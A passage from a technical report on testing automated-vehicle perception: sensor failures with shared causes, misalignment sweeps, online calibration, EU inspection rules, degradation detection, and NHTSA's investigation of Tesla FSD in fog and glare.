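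The time limits are also far too long for an automated driving system (ADS), which has no driver watching the road. A car earns most of the points if the assistance system switches off within two minutes of the blockage, in which time it could travel 1 km at 30 km/h with a covered sensor.

If a manufacturer declares that a blocked sensor causes no loss of performance, the laboratory covers that sensor and repeats a test the car has already passed, such as braking for a stationary car at the highest speed at which it previously avoided a collision. If the car fails the repeated test, it gets no points for that sensor. This part of the procedure is well suited to an ADS, and an authority could apply the same rule to every claim of redundancy in a safety case.

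Cleaning systems need their own test because they can turn a lasting failure into a short one. The tester could apply a measured layer of mud, let it dry, run the cleaner and record how much of its original range the sensor recovers. The test should also cover the supply of washer fluid. If five sensors each use 20 ml every five minutes on a salted road, they use 1.2 litres an hour and empty a four-litre tank in three hours and 20 minutes. Below freezing, the tester should check that the fluid does not turn to ice on the lens while the car is moving.

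### Driving with the remaining sensors

The effect of a sensor failure on perception depends partly on how the software combines the sensors. With late fusion, lidar detections remain available when the camera fails. If early fusion uses the camera image to colour lidar points, the system still has uncoloured points after a camera failure but no points after a lidar failure. The effect is harder to predict with mid-level fusion, because the network may receive a block of zeros that never appeared in training.

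Results for RoboDistill, the detector by Song and colleagues, suggest that a vehicle that switched to the detector's camera-only version after losing its lidar would keep roughly three-quarters of its clean score. A vehicle without a dedicated camera-only backup would probably keep less, because a network trained on both sensors may depend on the lidar even for objects that the cameras show clearly.

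Developers can prepare a fusion network by randomly removing one sensor's data during training, so that it learns to work with the remaining sensors. Alternatively, the software can give an unreliable sensor less weight or exclude it, an approach for which Possenti and colleagues cite *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures*, a 2025 paper by Park, Kim and colleagues. Both methods work best if the failure is obvious. A network trained on blank images may cope well with a dead camera but badly with a frozen one, so an authority should test types of failure that the manufacturer did not use in training.

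Testers should also break down the results by direction. Suppose a vehicle relies on six cameras, each of which covers a sixth of the objects around it, and its recall is 0.90. If the front camera fails, average recall falls only to 0.75, but recall straight ahead falls to zero. A rear camera failure would produce the same average but be much less dangerous on a motorway, at least until the vehicle had to change lanes to reach the roadside.

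### Failures with a shared cause

Manufacturers often justify several sensors by multiplying their failure probabilities. Suppose that the front camera, lidar and radar each have a one in 1,000 chance of being out of action during an hour of winter driving. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three together would be

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion

But the three sensors may sit within a metre of each other, behind the same frozen spray from the same lorry. If only 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the chance becomes

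0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20,000

This figure is 50,000 times higher than the first. Making each sensor's independent faults ten times rarer would hardly change it, but moving one sensor to the roof or heating it separately might help a great deal.

Possenti and colleagues make a similar argument about fusion software, which often implicitly assumes that sensors degrade independently. They think this assumption holds reasonably well for isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar, and less well for software, calibration and combined faults. But a single weather condition can also degrade several sensors at once. Their taxonomy lists rain, snow and ice on the covers as affecting all three types of sensor, and in the K-Radar experiment, heavy snow had covered both the camera and the lidar after five minutes.

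Sensors can also fail together because of a shared cause inside the car. One fuse may supply several cameras, one network switch may carry all the lidar and radar data, and one faulty clock may shift the timestamps of every sensor. A cleaning system can also be a shared cause if all its nozzles draw on the same tank.

Testing these causes requires fewer tests than trying every combination of failed sensors. A vehicle with the nuScenes set of six cameras, five radars and one lidar has 66 pairs of sensors that could fail and 220 groups of three, but it may have only about ten shared fuses, switches, clocks and exposed mounting areas. The manufacturer should list these, and the tester can disable each in turn. For frozen spray, the tester could wet all the front sensors at once in a cold chamber and then drive the car on a track. These tests also seem compatible with the EU's emphasis on single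 failures, because a blown fuse is one failure even if it disables four cameras.

In data-level tests, the Milan toolkit handles the camera, lidar and radar separately, so a tester has to schedule their faults for the same moment. FADE, a 2025 testing framework described by Possenti and colleagues, injects camera and lidar faults caused by the same environmental condition, which is closer to what happens on the road.

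### China's proposal for the UN guidance

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China submitted a proposal on sensor failures (ADS-19-21) on 10 February 2026 for the guidance document that will accompany the UN's rules on automated driving. A separate proposal at the same meeting covered failures of the automated driving system as a whole.

It is unclear whether any of China's wording survived. The drafters merged contributions into a single text for a workshop in April and May. GlobalAutoRegs describes that text as covering normal, critical and failure situations, and the version submitted to WP.29 in November still covers failures. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to Chinese and related UN rules, the latest revision also confirms that a system may combine sensor data with other information, such as maps. After a camera failure, a map could help a vehicle find the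 hard shoulder but would not show a broken-down car already there.

Another proposal, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, could matter more for testing. It would interpret "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" as any failure in the system's capability to drive within its operational design domain (ODD). An authority could then treat a mud-covered lens as a failure even though the camera's electronics work, and avoid the argument over which ISO standard applies.

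Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) reports that China's draft mandatory standard required validation tests to include failure scenarios, with extra conditions for tests in simulation. Chinese laboratories may therefore gain experience with compulsory failure tests before the UN group delivers its next amendments.

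## Testing tolerance of sensor misalignment

A half-degree lidar misalignment caused by a parking bump is harder to notice than a blown fuse that disables four cameras, because the lidar still delivers complete data on time. A misalignment test must measure how large an error the vehicle can tolerate, and the authority must then compare that limit with the errors that occur in service.

### What calibration covers, and how it drifts

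Calibration means measuring the values that software needs to interpret a sensor's data. Intrinsic calibration measures properties of the sensor itself, such as a camera's focal length and lens distortion. Extrinsic calibration measures the sensor's position and orientation, which *A Computationally Aware Multi Objective Framework for Camera LiDAR Calibration* (2025) defines by three rotations (yaw to the side, pitch up or down, and roll) and three distances. Time calibration aligns the sensors' clocks. Possenti and colleagues also include radiometric calibration, which concerns the strength of the measured signal.

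These values drift for different reasons and at different speeds:

| Cause | What changes | How it develops |
|---|---|---|
| Minor impact | Angle of a sensor in the bumper or on a corner | At once |
| Windscreen replacement | Camera angle, and the path of light through the glass | At once |
| Heat | Focal length, shape of brackets and housings | Comes and goes with temperature |
| Load | Pitch of the whole vehicle | Changes from trip to trip |
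| Vibration | Tightness of the mounts | Over months, or as a constant tremor |
| Lost synchronisation | Clock offset | At once, or growing steadily |

Very small movements are enough to misalign a sensor. Raising one side of a 10 cm bracket by 0.9 mm turns the sensor by 0.5°. On a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase, luggage that lowers the rear by 15 mm relative to the front pitches the whole car by 0.3°. Load is unusual because it tilts all the sensors together, so their measurements still agree with one another but are all wrong relative to the road.

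### How far objects appear to move

A yaw error of ε displaces an object at distance d sideways by

shift = d × tan(ε)

An error of 0.5° in a sensor's angle shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away by 0.87 m, about a quarter of a lane's width. An error in the sensor's position matters much less, because mounting a lidar 2 cm too far to the left shifts every measured position by 2 cm at any distance.

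Pitch errors matter most for a camera that estimates distance from the point where an object touches the road. If the camera is at height h above a flat road, that point appears at an angle of arctan(h/d) below the horizon. With a pitch error of ε, the software calculates

d′ = h / tan(arctan(h/d) ± ε)

For a camera 1.5 m above the road and an object 50 m away, the true angle below horizontal is only 1.72°, so an error of 0.3° places the object at about 61 m or 43 m, depending on the sign. The table gives the effects of other angles.

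| Angular error | Sideways shift at 100 m (yaw) | Estimated distance of an object at 50 m (camera pitch) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08° | 0.14 m | 48 or 52 m |
| 0.25° | 0.44 m | 44 or 59 m |
| 0.5° | 0.87 m | 39 or 71 m |
| 2.0° | 3.5 m | 23 m, or no answer because the point appears above the horizon |

The direction of a camera's pitch error matters for safety. If the camera points lower than the software assumes, objects seem farther away than they are. Suppose a car at 80 km/h needs half a second to react, can brake at no more than 6 m/s² and starts its response when a stationary lorry seems to be 61 m away. At that distance, it should stop with 8 m to spare, but if the lorry is really 50 m away, the car hits it at about 19 km/h. The opposite error makes the car brake early, which is usually less dangerous but could surprise the driver behind.

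Some intrinsic errors look almost the same as extrinsic ones. In a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, moving the image centre sideways by 10 pixels has nearly the same effect as a yaw error of 0.29°. A wrong focal length, by contrast, displaces objects near the edge of the image but not those in the middle.

A clock error can make objects appear in the wrong place when the vehicle or the objects are moving. If the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, an error of 50 ms shifts stationary objects by 1.5 m. For two sensors whose clocks disagree, the shift depends on the object's speed relative to the vehicle, so it is 3 m for an oncoming car at the same speed and zero for a car that the vehicle is following at a constant distance. Turning adds an angular error, which is 1° for 50 ms if the vehicle rotates at 20° per second at a junction. A test with a parked vehicle and stationary targets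 would not detect these errors.

### Running a misalignment sweep

The tester first measures the sensor's true alignment, since it may already be misaligned when the vehicle arrives. Surveying a target to within 1 cm at a distance of 20 m gives the angle to within about 0.03°, which is accurate enough for a sweep in steps of 0.1°.

The tester then changes one value at a time, in both directions, and keeps the rest correct. Each sensor has six extrinsic values and one clock value, so it needs 14 sweeps. At 20 steps per sweep, a vehicle with 12 sensors needs 3,360 runs of each traffic situation. Computers can do this many runs with recorded data or in simulation. On a track, the tester would have to run only the few sweeps that did the most harm in the computer runs.

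The test should use a traffic situation in which a small shift in an object's measured position affects the outcome. Good choices include a car driving close to the lane marking, a stopped car that only partly blocks the lane, and a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Most yaw errors would go unnoticed if the object were in the middle of an otherwise empty lane.

It is tempting to save runs by testing a large error first and stopping if the vehicle passes. This can give the wrong answer, because a large error is easier for the vehicle to notice. A sweep of lidar yaw might produce these results:

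| Yaw error | What the vehicle does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3° | Places the other car in the correct lane | Pass |
| 0.4 to 0.8° | Places it in the wrong lane and drives on | Fail |
| 0.9 to 2.0° | Notices the error and stops safely | Pass |

Testing only at 0° and 2° would reveal no problem. Testers have to keep increasing the misalignment past the point of failure until the vehicle reliably detects the error. The report should give the angle at which failure begins and the angle at which detection becomes reliable.

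The next tests combine errors, and the results depend on the directions of those errors. If the camera is off by 0.3° to the left and the lidar by 0.3° to the right, they place a car 100 m away in positions about 1 m apart. The software may report two cars or discard one sensor's detection. If both are off by 0.3° to the left, they report the same position, which is wrong by 0.52 m. A vehicle that handles the first case well may fail the second, because there is no disagreement to detect. The tester should also combine a pitch error with a full load, and a yaw error with a clock error during a turn.

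The range of misalignment that a system tolerates is of little use unless the report also shows how far sensors drift in service. The manufacturer could measure this drift when vehicles come in for maintenance, before anyone adjusts the sensors. An invented example shows how the report might present the two together. In it, a negative pitch means the camera points lower than the software assumes.

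| Value | Tolerated range | Range covering 99% of vehicles in service |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar yaw | −0.4° to +0.4° | −0.3° to +0.3° |
| Front camera pitch | −0.2° to +0.5° | −0.3° to +0.3° |
| Camera clock | −40 to +40 ms | −5 to +5 ms |

The tolerated range for camera pitch is wider in total than the range of drift in service, but the camera still fails the comparison because its pitch drifts too far in the dangerous direction on some vehicles. The manufacturer could fit a stiffer bracket, correct the pitch while the vehicle is moving, or make the software less dependent on pitch.

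Rare, large misalignments deserve particular attention. If yaw drift followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2°, about 1.2% of vehicles would drift by more than 0.5° in either direction, or 124 in a fleet of 10,000. Real drift probably has a longer tail, because most vehicles never suffer an impact but a few suffer a severe one.

### Turning the sensor or changing the numbers

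A tester can misalign a sensor physically, for example by putting a thin shim under its bracket, or leave the sensor alone and change the calibration values in the software. Both methods create the same mismatch between the data and the angle the software assumes.

Altering the calibration values takes little effort, is exactly repeatable, and works on recordings. But it does not change the sensor's view, because the sensor still points where it should. This hardly matters for a wide-angle camera at 0.5°. It matters more for a lidar with a narrow vertical field of view, because pitching the lidar up by 1° raises its beams by 1.7 m at 100 m, enough to send some of them over a pedestrian's head. Altering the values also does not reproduce the optical effects of a new windscreen. Several programs in the vehicle may keep their own copies of the calibration, and changing only one copy creates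 a fault that a bump while parking could not cause.

Physically shifting a sensor changes its view and leaves every copy of the calibration wrong in the same way, as a real impact would. But this is slow, and the tester has to measure the resulting angle each time. A shim also can't easily produce 0.1° of yaw without adding some roll, and it can't introduce a clock error.

Neither method reproduces a loose mount unless the tester makes the sensor or the values move during the run. A bracket that vibrates by 0.3° in each direction has an average error of zero, so software that averages over time could miss it, even though each image is misaligned. Slow drift is hard to reproduce in a day, and a sudden shift of 0.5° may trigger an alarm that the same change spread over six months would not.

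A reasonable compromise is to physically misalign each sensor in perhaps three ways, then reproduce each misalignment with altered values. If the vehicle responds the same way to both, the tester can use altered values for the rest of the sweep. If it does not, the tester should trust the physical result and investigate the difference.

### How much detectors lose

*MambaFusion* (2026) tests a detector that fuses camera and lidar data under a range of misalignments. The researchers rotated the assumed camera positions by up to 2.0° and left the lidar coordinates fixed. They compared the detector with and without a module that learns to align features from the two sensors.

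At 0.5° of misalignment, which the researchers describe as a realistic level of drift in the field, the detector kept 98.1% of its clean performance with the module and 96.7% without it. At 2.0°, the module raised the nuScenes detection score (NDS) by 6.5 points. It added 1.6 points with perfect alignment, so about 4.9 points of the gain at 2.0° came from protection against misalignment. The researchers report that the module cut the loss at 2.0° by 52%. If they compared each version with its own clean score, the detector lost about 9.4 points without the module and 4.5 with it.

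A loss of 2 to 3% at 0.5° may understate the problem, because the scoring rules are lenient about this kind of error. nuScenes only scores objects up to 50 m away, and at that distance a yaw error of 0.5° shifts an object by 0.44 m. Its strictest matching distance is 0.5 m. A detector could therefore misplace every object by 0.44 m without losing average precision, though the position error would lower its NDS slightly. On a motorway, the same angular error could make a car 100 m ahead appear to be in the wrong lane.

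The sweep also moved only the camera, while the lidar still supplied accurate positions. A misaligned lidar would probably do more harm to a detector that takes most of its geometry from lidar than to one that relies mainly on cameras. An authority should therefore not accept a camera sweep as evidence that a system tolerates lidar misalignment.

### Correcting misalignment while driving

Many developers try to estimate the calibration continuously from ordinary driving data, which is called online calibration. The software searches for features that both sensors can measure, such as the edge of a building, and calculates the rotation and shift that would align the two measurements.

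*RLCNet* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate the misalignment between lidar, radar and camera, pair by pair. It then adjusts the estimates so that a point converted from lidar to radar, then to camera and back to lidar, should return to where it started. The researchers report mean errors below 0.25° and 1.5 cm. Their monitoring method, which uses a weighted moving average, detects drifts as small as 0.08° and 1.6 cm from two consecutive frames.

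These figures are impressive, but detecting a drift is easier than correcting it. If corrections are typically off by about 0.25°, applying one to a sensor that has drifted by 0.08° could make the alignment worse. A remaining error of 0.25° in camera pitch would also place an object at 50 m up to 9 m too far away. For small drifts, raising a maintenance warning may be safer than applying the correction.

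*Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) describes a check that accepts a correction only if confidence in it is high enough. The check matters when each correction is the starting point for the next, because an error can then carry over. The researchers tested their protocol with artificial drift in the extrinsic values. They did not include clock errors, and they make no claim about how well a vehicle would drive with the corrected values.

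*Cal or No Cal?* (2025) addresses the narrower task of detecting lidar-camera misalignment in real time. Detection may be enough for certification if the vehicle can then stop safely or continue without the affected sensor. *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations* (2026) addresses large initial errors, which are more typical of an impact than of slow drift. A manufacturer should state the range of misalignment its method covers, because accuracy near perfect alignment is weak evidence that the method can recover from a 5° error.

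Methods that compare sensors only with one another cannot detect a misalignment that all the sensors share. If the camera, lidar and radar sit on one roof rack and the rack turns by 0.5°, their calibrations relative to one another remain consistent. *FlowCalib* (2026) detects misalignment between the lidar and the vehicle from the apparent motion of the scene between scans. When a car drives straight ahead at 25 m/s with its lidar turned by 0.5°, stationary objects seem to slide sideways at 0.22 m/s. A tester can turn the whole rack to check whether a method misses this kind of misalignment.

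Online calibration needs separate tests. After introducing a known error, the tester should record how far the vehicle drives before correcting it, how large the remaining error is and how the vehicle behaves in the meantime. A method that needs 2 km to converge leaves the sensor misaligned for 80 seconds at 90 km/h. The tests should include fog and featureless roads, where the software has few edges to match. Some runs should start with perfect alignment to check whether the software misaligns a correctly aligned sensor.

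### Calibration after a repair

A certified vehicle can leave a workshop with worse sensor alignment than it had on the test track. Workshops commonly calibrate a windscreen camera by placing a patterned board in front of the car. If the board is 2 m away and 1 cm too far to one side, the resulting yaw error is 0.29°. At 5 m, the same offset causes an error of only 0.11°, but many workshops have little space.

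The approval test should cover the repair procedure as well as the repaired car. The manufacturer could have several ordinary workshops replace the windscreen and calibrate the camera, and a laboratory could then measure the camera's angle each time. If the angles vary by more than the tolerated range, the instructions or the equipment needs to change. One run should skip the calibration, because some workshop will eventually forget it. The vehicle should then disable automated driving or correct the error safely.

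Under point 7.2 of Annex II to the European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, the manufacturer must manage sensor wear for as long as the system is available on the vehicle, even after the warranty ends. The operating manual must cover checks and maintenance, and the manufacturer must submit it with the application for approval. Annex II sets no alignment tolerance, but these duties give an authority some basis for asking that the manual state one, along with the repairs that require a new calibration.

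After a crash, the system may resume normal operation only once self-checks or an operator has confirmed that the vehicle is in a safe state. A self-check of the electronics would pass a misaligned lidar that otherwise works, and a remote operator could hardly see an error of half a degree. For automated valet parking, the European Commission requires the car to stop when it sustains recognised damage. This requirement does not cover unrecognised bumps, which are a common cause of sensor misalignment in parked cars.

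### Periodic inspections

Point 12 of Annex II requires that inspectors be able to check the status of the automated driving system (ADS) from the warning signal. They must also be able to check its functionality and software integrity through an electronic interface, where the vehicle's design allows this and the necessary data are available. Neither check measures a sensor's angle, and if the vehicle has not detected that its lidar is misaligned, the warning light will be off and the software will be intact.

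EU inspections are about to change, though mainly for driver assistance. The Council of the EU announced a provisional agreement with the European Parliament on 2 December 2026 (*Roadworthiness package*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (2026), periodic tests will include systems such as automatic emergency braking, and authorities will be able to require a safety assessment after a major accident. Both institutions still have to formally adopt the deal. Member states will then have three years to write it into national law.

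Negotiators found it hard to agree on such checks. The Commission had proposed 62 new test items for electronic safety systems. A compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Preparation of the Council meeting (Transport, Telecommunications and Energy)* (2025) merged some of these with existing items, made others voluntary and deleted the rest. The tests depend on manufacturers' data, and some governments worried about complexity and training inspectors.

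For several electronic systems, a draft annex from the Council of the EU lists missing or damaged parts, incorrect software, a warning light and implausible operation among the reasons to fail a vehicle. An inspector could perhaps treat a misaligned sensor as implausible operation, but would need a way to detect it. A June 2026 negotiating text from the Council describes a more promising method, in which the inspector activates a safety system and evaluates the sensor values or measures performance with external equipment.

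An inspector could test for misalignment by parking the car in front of targets at known positions and reading out where its sensors place them. At 10 m, an error of 0.1° shifts a target's measured position by 1.7 cm. The inspector would also have to know the car's exact orientation, since a 5 mm difference between the sideways positions of the front and rear axles turns the car by 0.1°. An inspection hall could probably detect errors of 0.3° or more at a reasonable cost, which would catch most bad repairs.

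Even good inspections are too infrequent to be the main safeguard against sensor misalignment. Under the agreement, the minimum inspection frequency for cars more than four years old remains once every two years. If impacts happen at random times between inspections, a sensor knocked out of alignment will stay that way for a year on average before the next inspection. A car that drives itself for one hour a day would drive for 365 hours with the misaligned sensor in that time. The vehicle therefore has to detect dangerous misalignment itself, and inspections are more useful for checking that it still can.

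## Testing whether the vehicle notices that its perception has degraded

Degradation detection is a system's ability to recognize that its perception has fallen below the level it needs. A vehicle that notices its lidar is misaligned can stop using it, and one that notices fog can slow down. Object-detection scores do not measure this ability. Two vehicles that both miss a pedestrian 60 m away in fog get the same score for that pedestrian, even if one has slowed to 30 km/h because of the fog and the other is still driving at 80 km/h.

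### Four kinds of evidence, and how each fails

| Evidence | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor self-check | A dark patch stays in place while the scenery moves | The sensor works normally, but fog or glare limits what it can measure |
| Disagreement between sensors | The radar reports a car that the camera does not | Both sensors miss the car |
| Confidence estimates | The software becomes less sure of its detections | The software has not detected the object at all |
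| Measured visibility | Distant lane markings look fainter than near ones | There are no markings, or the fog starts beyond them |

Self-checks are best at finding dead or dirty sensors, but even dirt can be hard to detect. NHTSA investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely with an app. According to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*, Tesla released six software updates to better detect blocked cameras, and further updates to reduce missed blockages in wet and snowy conditions. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, reports that the sixth update added detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were few and minor, but said it was not ruling out a defect.

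Electrek also claims that Tesla's system sometimes fails to detect condensation inside its camera housings. A tester could check this by moving a car from a warm, humid hall into freezing air.

Comparing sensors works less well when the same condition affects them all. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 20% of the cars ahead in fog. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss 4% of the cars, and they disagree about another 32%. But if the same dense patches of fog defeat both sensors, they might both miss 15% of the cars and disagree about only 10%. The software then has fewer disagreements to detect, even though both sensors miss more cars. A vehicle with only cameras has even less to compare, because the same fog obscures every camera's view.

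Confidence estimates can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose that in clear air the software detects five near cars with a confidence of 0.95 and five distant ones with 0.75, an average of 0.85. In fog, it loses the five distant cars and its confidence in the near ones drops to 0.90. The average rises to 0.90 even though half the cars are missing, because the software gives no confidence score to objects it doesn't detect. In one of the real drives by Vassilev and colleagues, all five models gave the same wrong output, that there was no stop sign.

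One solution is to look for things that should be there. If a map shows a road sign that the vehicle normally detects at 100 m, and today it detects the sign only at 40 m, something is wrong even if the road ahead looks empty. The vehicle can also estimate visibility from two similar lane markings at distances d₁ and d₂. If B₁ and B₂ are the differences in brightness between each marking and the road around it, then by day

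V = 3 × (d₂ − d₁) / ln(B₁ / B₂)

If a road marking 50 m away has 41% of the contrast of one 20 m away, visibility is about 100 m. This estimate is wrong if the far marking is worn. At night it needs a correction, because headlamps light the near marking more strongly, which would make clear air look like fog. The method also cannot measure a fog bank that starts 100 m ahead.

### The timeline from onset to safe state

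A test of degradation detection has to record five moments. In the example below, a vehicle enters dense fog at 90 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s².

| Moment | How the tester establishes it | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Instruments beside the track | 0 s | 0 m |
| Recognition | The vehicle's internal log | 1.5 s | 38 m |
| Alert or decision | The log, plus a camera and microphone in the cabin | 2.0 s | 50 m |
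| Start of fallback | Measured deceleration or steering | 2.5 s | 63 m |
| Safe state | Final speed and position | 8.8 s | 141 m |

Onset is hard to define because a good system could recognise fog before the vehicle enters it. A driver may see a fog bank from 200 m away, which is eight seconds before entering it at 25 m/s. The tester should therefore record both when the fog comes into view and when the vehicle enters it.

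When fog thickens slowly, the visibility at which the vehicle recognises it is a better measure than the recognition time. If visibility falls by 2 m per second, an instrument that reads 10 m too high makes the recorded onset five seconds late, so a recognition time would mean very little. Recognition times are better kept for abrupt changes.

Recognition happens inside the software, so the tester depends on the manufacturer's log to time it. The vehicle's later responses are visible from outside, so the tester can check the log against them. If the log shows recognition after 0.5 seconds but the vehicle does nothing for another four seconds, either the log entry does not mean what the manufacturer says or the decision is too slow. An end-to-end model may have no separate recognition step to log, so the tester can measure only the time from the onset of degradation to the first visible response.

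### Missed alarms and false alarms

Most degradation detectors probably calculate some kind of score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fog but also causes more alarms in clear weather. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving are foggy, and a developer compares three settings:

| Setting | Foggy minutes without an alarm | Clear minutes with a false alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
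|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 83% |
| Medium | 5 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 51% |
| Strict | 20 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 11% |

Even at the medium setting, half the alarms are false, because clear weather is so much more common than fog. False alarms occur about once every 100 minutes. In a driver assistance system, drivers would learn to ignore the warning. In an automated driving system (ADS), each false alarm could cause an unnecessary stop on a motorway.

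Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but delays the response. If the software raises an alarm only after 15 consecutive bad frames, at ten frames per second, a brief flash of sunlight will not trigger it, but the vehicle will drive 38 m into the fog before it responds, as in the timeline above.

A vehicle whose alarm was always on would pass every fog test, so the tester also needs clear-weather runs to measure false alarms. These runs should include sights that software could mistake for fog or a blocked lens, such as steam from a drain, a white lorry that fills the image, or the bright end of a tunnel. A few hours on a track cannot establish a rate as low as one false alarm in 100 hours, so the manufacturer also has to supply records from ordinary driving.

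Testers also need a rule for conditions that the vehicle can deal with. In its investigation of Tesla, NHTSA counts only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with bright light. Under this rule, an alarm in light rain would usually be false if the wipers work and correct if they have failed.

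### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public record of degradation detection on real roads comes from that investigation. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a driver assistance system that a human must supervise. FSD relies only on cameras to see the road ahead. NHTSA has not reached a final conclusion about the alleged defect.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, which it knew of from mandatory crash reports. In each, a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or a similar condition reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or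 Sun Glare* on CarComplaints.com, a 2021 Model Y hit the pedestrian and the other three cars were Model 3s.

In its first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA suggested that drivers might not realise they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain (ODD). An ADS, by contrast, has to enforce its own limits. The agency also asked how long before each crash the last visibility alert had appeared, and which warnings the system generates internally without showing them to the driver. If the software recorded poor visibility but the driver saw no warning, the fault lies in the alert rather than in the system's recognition of the problem.

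On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles, now including the 2025 and 2026 model years, and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

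In 2024, the alleged defect was that the system's controls failed to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 allegation was more specific, that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

The agency's summary of the first phase, which has the same title, explains the change. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD gave no alert or gave it too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This fits the weakness of confidence estimates described above, although the public documents do not explain how the software decides that visibility is poor.

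Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

This estimate is not very reassuring. Even if the update would have prevented all three crashes, Tesla does not expect that it would have changed the other six. "Affected" could also mean much less than "prevented", for example an alert half a second earlier. But nine crashes are too few to estimate how much the update helps in general. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns covered both the original and the updated system.

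The nine crashes do not show how often FSD fails to notice fog, because crash reports leave out trips on which it warned the driver in time and missed warnings that did no harm. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. It has since asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather, so those figures alone will not give a crash rate in fog.

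In Tesla's defence, drivers can usually see fog or glare themselves, and the driver of a supervised system is responsible for responding to it. But drivers can't see whether the software is still working properly, and many will reasonably assume it is if the car keeps driving smoothly and gives no warning.

### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request is useful well beyond this case because questions 7 and 8 come close to specifying a test.

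Question 7 covers the timeline. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, and for each level of severity, Tesla must give the time

- from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to any alert
- from the alert to disengagement.

Tesla must also describe any braking, deceleration or steering at or before disengagement. There is no interval that ends in a safe state, because the driver is supposed to take over. Tesla must also say which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Manufacturers should have to disclose these conditions before approval too, since testers could otherwise spend days discovering a weakness the engineers already know about.

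Question 8 asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which FSD detects an object, the maximum distance at which it classifies one, and the accuracy of its relative speed measurements. Tesla must give each figure for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where severity varies, Tesla must state known parameters such as visibility or fog density. If Tesla has no measurements or comparable test data, it must explain how it expects performance to differ from clear conditions and why.

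The answers to the two questions are most useful together. Suppose a system detects a stopped car at 150 m in clear air and at 40 m in fog. At 90 km/h, the automated vehicle would reach the stopped car 6 seconds after detecting it in clear air, but only 1.6 seconds after detecting it in fog. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up and start braking, an alert triggered by the stopped car will come too late in fog, however fast the software is. The alert therefore has to respond to the fog itself, before there is any object to detect.

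Question 8 would need changes before an authority could use it in a test. A maximum distance may describe the system's best run. If the system detects a car at 120 m in one run out of twenty but reliably only at 60 m, the 60 m figure matters more for safety. The question also does not specify a target.

Several other questions concern the balance between missed and false alarms. Question 15 asks for counts of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses for two versions of the visibility monitor, along with their thresholds and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data. Question 16 asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes caused more misses. These are the right questions, because a company that receives many complaints about needless braking has an incentive to raise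 the threshold.

In Question 14, the agency asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. The reason may have been a good one, since a quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying. But it also makes a correct alert easier to miss, and a driver looking at a phone may not notice a yellow message. In a 2025 email, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, raised a related concern about a feature that would recommend FSD to drivers who seemed drowsy, although the system needs constant supervision.

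Drivers have less reason to take over when fog appears if they believe the system can handle it. The agency asked Tesla whether various public statements were accurate, including the company's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

The agency also wants details of "direct photon-counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Better processing of the camera's raw signal could plausibly help with glare, where an object's light reaches the sensor but a much stronger light swamps it. It is likely to help much less in dense fog, which removes most of the object's light before it reaches the sensor. The agency also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public.

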